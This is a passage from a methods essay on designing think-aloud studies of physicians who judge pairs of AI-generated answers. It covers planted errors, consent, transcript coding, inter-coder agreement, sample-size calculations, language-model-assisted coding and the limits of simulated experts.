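Every physician judges the same 45 pairs of answers in a random order. In 15 pairs, the researchers have planted an error in one of two otherwise similar answers. In the other 30, a panel of specialists has agreed beforehand which answer is better. The panel may sometimes be wrong. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), in which 15 experts rated simulated counselling sessions, uses their average ratings as a professional standard for comparison but does not treat them as error-free.

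All three groups then judge the 20 held-back pairs in silence. In some pairs, the two answers differ only in tone or layout. Before anyone looks at the verdicts, the researchers write down the criteria they found in the transcripts and which answer each criterion favours. The physicians list their criteria a week before the first session, so the researchers can tell which ones the physicians could state without being recorded.

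| Question | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Does talking change the verdict? | Choices and accuracy in the silent group and the other two |
| Is the talk complete and true? | What physicians say they read and what mouse tracking shows they uncovered |
| Does it reveal unstated criteria? | Criteria voiced in the sessions and those on the earlier lists |
| Does it improve rubrics and reward models? | Predictions of held-back verdicts with and without the voiced criteria |
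| Does it show where evaluators are fooled? | Remarks about the planted errors that physicians missed |

The silent group's microphones should be on too. Otherwise, the groups would differ in whether anyone was listening as well as in whether they talked. The team should get everyone's agreement to think aloud before assigning them to groups, because people who dislike talking might drop out of a think-aloud group but stay in the silent one.

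The best test of a voiced criterion is whether it helps predict the silent group's held-out verdicts, since thinking aloud could not have led anyone in that group to adopt it. The researchers would first predict these verdicts from the physicians' written lists and from weights fitted to their earlier choices, then add the voiced criteria and check whether the predictions improved. They could use the same verdicts to compare reward models trained with and without the transcripts.

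Leaving transcripts out of the held-back pairs matters because a transcript can reveal the choice. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* used 44,038 transcripts of people choosing between risky options, each paired with the choice. Language models that analysed the speech predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models did. But when someone says "B, definitely", a developer can predict her choice from that remark without learning anything about her criteria.

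### Recruitment, consent and warm-up

Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited their ten scientists through internal networks at a NASA research centre and did not pay them. The counselling study recruited through practitioners' networks, paid 500 yen for every three sessions rated, and included some of its own coauthors as evaluators. Volunteers like these may take more care than people who grade AI answers for a living. A developer studying how its own overseers judge should recruit from those overseers, pay them their usual rate, and record each person's experience with language models.

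Researchers should use the consent form to tell participants who will hear the recordings and whether anyone will train a model on them. A voice can identify a person even after researchers remove her name, and a physician may mention a patient. Sending recordings to an outside transcription service adds to the risk. Martin-Boyle and colleagues ran an open model on local machines, a setup meant for organisations with strict security rules. Before starting, the team should also consult an ethics board and promise that no employer will see an individual's transcript.

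Physicians in the think-aloud group would receive Ericsson and Simon's instructions and practise on simple sums, and all three groups would practise on a few pairs of answers. If the researcher demonstrates on a pair and remarks on its layout, the physicians may start to notice layout. Van den Broek (2026) warns that demonstrations steer people this way in *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, a guide to studying readers. He suggests including examples of every kind of response if a demonstration is necessary.

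The team also has to decide how long to let a participant stay silent before reminding them to talk. *Using Large Language Models for Automated Coding of Self-Regulated Learning* (Ren, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which a researcher said "Please keep talking" after three seconds. That may suit students working through mathematics problems, but a physician needs over a minute to read a 300-word answer. Waiting 15 seconds or more would interrupt her less often, and the researchers should log each reminder so they can check whether it affected the verdict.

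In van den Broek's own studies, readers reported their thoughts after every sentence. This captures thoughts soon after they occur, but it interrupts the reading. It would be a particularly bad choice for studying overseers because it would make them go through every sentence, so researchers could never observe an overseer skipping the sentence with the error.

### From recording to codes

Transcripts should include pauses, false starts and murmurs, even if nobody codes them later. Software can transcribe most of the speech, but it makes odd mistakes. Wurgaft and colleagues found that Whisper, their transcription model, tended to turn silence into stock phrases such as "Thank you." In a medical study, someone should listen again to any passage that contains a dose or a drug name.

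The next step is to divide each transcript into segments for coding. Ren and colleagues' coders made each segment the smallest piece that made sense out of context and allowed it only one code. If two codes fitted, they split the segment further or left it uncoded. The physician's "Sixty-five? I thought it was sixty. Must have changed" would become two segments, a doubt and its dismissal. *Segmenting the Data*, a chapter on analysing verbal data, recommends dividing the whole dataset before coding any of it. This stops a coder who hopes to find remarks about safety from splitting sentences in ways that increase the number of such remarks.

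Van den Broek advises choosing categories in advance, preferably from a theory, because responses vary too much for others to reproduce categories invented afterwards. But a team looking for unstated criteria can't list them all beforehand. It could draft the codebook from a third of the physicians' transcripts, then finalize the definitions and apply them to the rest.

Each transcript segment needs one code for its topic, such as safety or length, and another for whether the comment is positive, negative or neutral, since a physician may mention length without holding it against the answer. A third code would record whether the physician was voicing a thought, explaining a judgment or reading aloud. If the think-aloud group explained its judgments as often as the group required to give reasons, the study would not have compared thinking aloud with explaining.

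At least one coder should be a physician. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues developed their scheme, scientists and a model developer separately coded criticisms of AI answers, and only 20 of the 49 codes they produced were common to both. One answer, about testing a set of microphones, left out the main early test. The developer coded this as missing information, while the scientist also saw that the order of events was muddled.

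Coders should not know a physician's group, her verdict, or where the planted errors are. Showing them segments from different people in random order helps conceal this information, although explanations will still be recognizable. Coders also need some context, because "fine" could refer to a dose or to the length of a paragraph. In Ren and colleagues' preliminary tests, language models coded most accurately when they saw the five preceding remarks. After this coding, two other people who know where the errors are can decide whether each physician who missed an error failed to check it, misjudged it, or discounted it.

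### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code at least part of the material independently. Suppose they sort 100 segments into "safety" and "other":

| | Coder 2: safety | Coder 2: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: safety | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Coder 1: other | 10 | 40 | 50 |

They agree on 80 segments, but they would have agreed on many of these by luck. Each coder uses each category half the time, so if they coded at random, both would choose "safety" on 25% of segments and "other" on another 25%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond this expected agreement of 50%:

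κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed.

The same percentage of agreement is less impressive when one category is rare. Suppose each coder marks ten of the 100 segments as "tone", but they have only five of these in common. They agree on 90 segments, but chance would give 82, so kappa is only 0.44. Ren and colleagues' human coders agreed on 74.0% of remarks in mathematics and 79.2% in biology, yet their kappas were almost identical, at 0.65 and 0.66. The team should report agreement for each code separately, because overall kappa can be good even when agreement on a rare criterion is poor.

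It also helps to have people code some segments twice. In *EngTrace* (2025), 15 experts labelled each step of AI solutions to engineering problems without knowing which model had written them. The experts' agreement with one another, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.781. When they relabelled some of the solutions later, their kappa with their own earlier labels was 0.828. Much of the disagreement between experts could therefore have come from each expert's own inconsistency, which a clearer codebook might not remove.

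### How many experts the study needs

Suppose silent physicians choose the correct answer 70% of the time, and the team wants to know if talking lowers this to 65%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% threshold. If all judgements were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370

But judgements by the same physician are not independent, because some physicians are better than others. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's to 1 for identical. If it is 0.05 and each physician judges 45 pairs, the number of judgements has to rise by a factor of:

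1 + (45 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.2

That makes about 4,400 judgements per group, which requires 98 physicians in each group and 294 altogether. If each works four hours at $170 an hour, their time will cost about $200,000.

Even if each physician made 200 judgements, the study would still need 76 physicians per group, and no number of extra judgements would bring that below 69. The value of 0.05 is a guess, so the team should estimate it in a pilot. If it were 0.10, each group would need 165 physicians.

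Even the full study would be too small to detect a fall from 70% to 65% on the pairs with planted errors alone. Only 15 of the 45 pairs contain them, so this would take about 156 physicians per group. Comparing each of the other two groups with the silent one also makes a false positive more likely, and using a stricter threshold to correct for that would require still more physicians.

A smaller study would have each physician judge half the pairs in silence and half while thinking aloud, with half the physicians starting in silence. Comparing each physician's silent and think-aloud judgments removes the differences between physicians, so about 60 could replace the 196 in the silent and think-aloud groups. This assumes that talking affects everyone equally and that its effects stop when the talking does. Barkaoui's results with essay raters give some reason to doubt the first assumption.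 The second is especially risky for physicians who have just been explaining their reasons.

Most think-aloud studies are much smaller than this. With 12 physicians in each group, the 540 judgements per group would provide only as much information as about 169 independent ones. The study would detect a fall of five percentage points about one time in six. Even if the two groups performed equally well, the uncertainty would be about 10 points in either direction, so the study could not rule out that thinking aloud had seriously harmed performance.

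Yet the same 12 physicians could be enough to discover a criterion. If they mention it in 3% of judgements, as in the earlier example, it should come up about 16 times in 540 judgements. Even if only 30% of physicians ever mention it, the chance that none of the 12 will is about 1.4%. A researcher needs to hear a criterion only once or twice to write it down and test it, but ruling out reactivity requires a precise measurement of the difference between groups.

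### Coding thousands of recordings

The full study would produce 8,820 recorded judgements from the two groups that talk. Wurgaft and colleagues, who had 6,400 recordings from the Game of 24, used Whisper to transcribe the speech and a language model to discard transcripts unrelated to the game.

Another language model then turned each remaining transcript into a graph of the player's search. Each point is a set of available numbers, and each line is an operation that leads to a new set. If a player with 2, 2, 4 and 6 said, "Six times four is twenty-four, and two minus two is nothing," the graph would go from {2, 2, 4, 6} to {2, 2, 24} and then to {0, 24}. The model had ten worked examples to follow. A program checked its graphs for impossible moves and sent faulty ones back for correction up to five times.

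The researchers removed 1,240 trials with irrelevant speech, 174 from people with too few usable trials, 17 with corrupted sound, and 22 that repeated a practice problem. This left 4,947 trials from 541 people. In a study of overseers, the team should keep the verdicts from any trials it drops for poor speech, so that the comparison with the silent group stays fair.

Two of the researchers also each coded 50 trials by hand, which took them 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, coding every trial would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in less than two hours for $74, or about 1.5 cents per trial. These figures exclude the work of designing the scheme and writing the examples.

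All seven models the researchers tried agreed with the human coders significantly less than the coders agreed with each other, though the best model came close. The choice of model also affected the findings. In Claude's graphs, players who set one intermediate goal, such as making 12 first, solved 65% of problems, compared with 53% for players who set none. The researchers report that such patterns were weaker or not significant in graphs from two other models, which made more errors.

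### When there is no fixed set of moves

This method suits arithmetic because a program can check that six times four is 24 and that the player had a six and a four. Even in the game, though, the graphs could not represent remarks like "There has to be some multiplication here." An overseer may make few remarks of any other kind. A model coding her speech therefore has to use a codebook to interpret remarks such as "big block of text, this one," and only people can check its interpretations, such as whether that remark is a complaint.

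Ren and colleagues tested this kind of coding on 600 remarks by students thinking aloud. Three language models classified whether a particular code applied to each remark, which it did for half of them. On average, the models were right 78% of the time in mathematics but only 56% in biology, where guessing would have given 50%. They had particular trouble when biology students expressed doubt indirectly, as in "I'm guessing from the example they have here, that P is the dominant allele." Physicians are likely to express doubts about AI answers in a similar way.

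These results would look worse with a rare code. The best of the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found about 58% of the remarks that deserved a code and wrongly applied it to about 16% of those that didn't. At the same error rates, if a criterion appeared in 2% of segments, only about 7% of the segments the model flagged would be correct. *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (2025) reports that rare codes in research on learning are hard to detect automatically but can be the most meaningful, and a study of implicit criteria has the same difficulty.

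The three models date from 2024, and newer work is more encouraging. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) had six language models code conversations in which users put pressure on chatbots. Four of the six agreed with the human coders better than one of the humans did. The improvement came from the codebook rather than from the models' general ability. When a model tried to write a codebook, it proposed 34 categories, several of which later failed a reliability check. These conversations were typed, which made them tidier than muttered speech. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), the best of four small open models reached a kappa of only 0.50 with a human coder when sorting people's open-ended interpretations into nine categories.

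One way to test a model's coding is to partly control how participants think, then check whether the codes reflect it. In one experiment in *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols*, researchers instructed people on how to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and language models detected the resulting changes of strategy from what people said. A team studying physicians could similarly ask a few of them to judge only on safety, or only on clarity.

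For the main study, people could code a random sample from each group and a model could code the rest. A person would then check every segment that the model assigned to a rare code. The random sample would show how many rare-code segments the model had missed. If the model came from the same company as the AI answers under review, the team should repeat the coding with another company's model.

### Why simulated experts are a poor substitute

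Asking a language model to think aloud like a physician would save a developer the $200,000, but the model might not talk the way a physician does. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested a similar idea using 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to continue as a novice would. The model's remarks were longer and more elaborate than the students' own and followed more smoothly from what came before. For example, after one student said only "Two atoms," the model worked through the whole problem.

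The model also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of steps right, but the model's estimates of their chance of success averaged 69%. With more information about the problem and the student's progress, the average estimate rose to 83% and the imitation became even more unnaturally coherent.

The model was imitating novices from a very simple prompt. Experts speak more coherently, so a simulated physician might sound more convincing, and a newer model or a better prompt might also help. But a convincing transcript would not show which sentences real physicians skip or which false statements they believe. A model that knows the correct weight limit for apixaban may notice an error that most physicians miss, and a model that doesn't know it may miss the error for reasons that don't apply to physicians.

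*Cognitive Echo* (2025) proposes using models trained on simulated student experiences to make think-aloud reports more complete and authentic. In a study of overseers, this could fill omissions with invented thoughts. If a physician is silent for ten seconds and a model supplies a plausible thought, the transcript will look more complete, but nobody will know whether she had that thought. Simulated transcripts are safer for preparation, such as training coders or finding gaps in the codebook before the first session.
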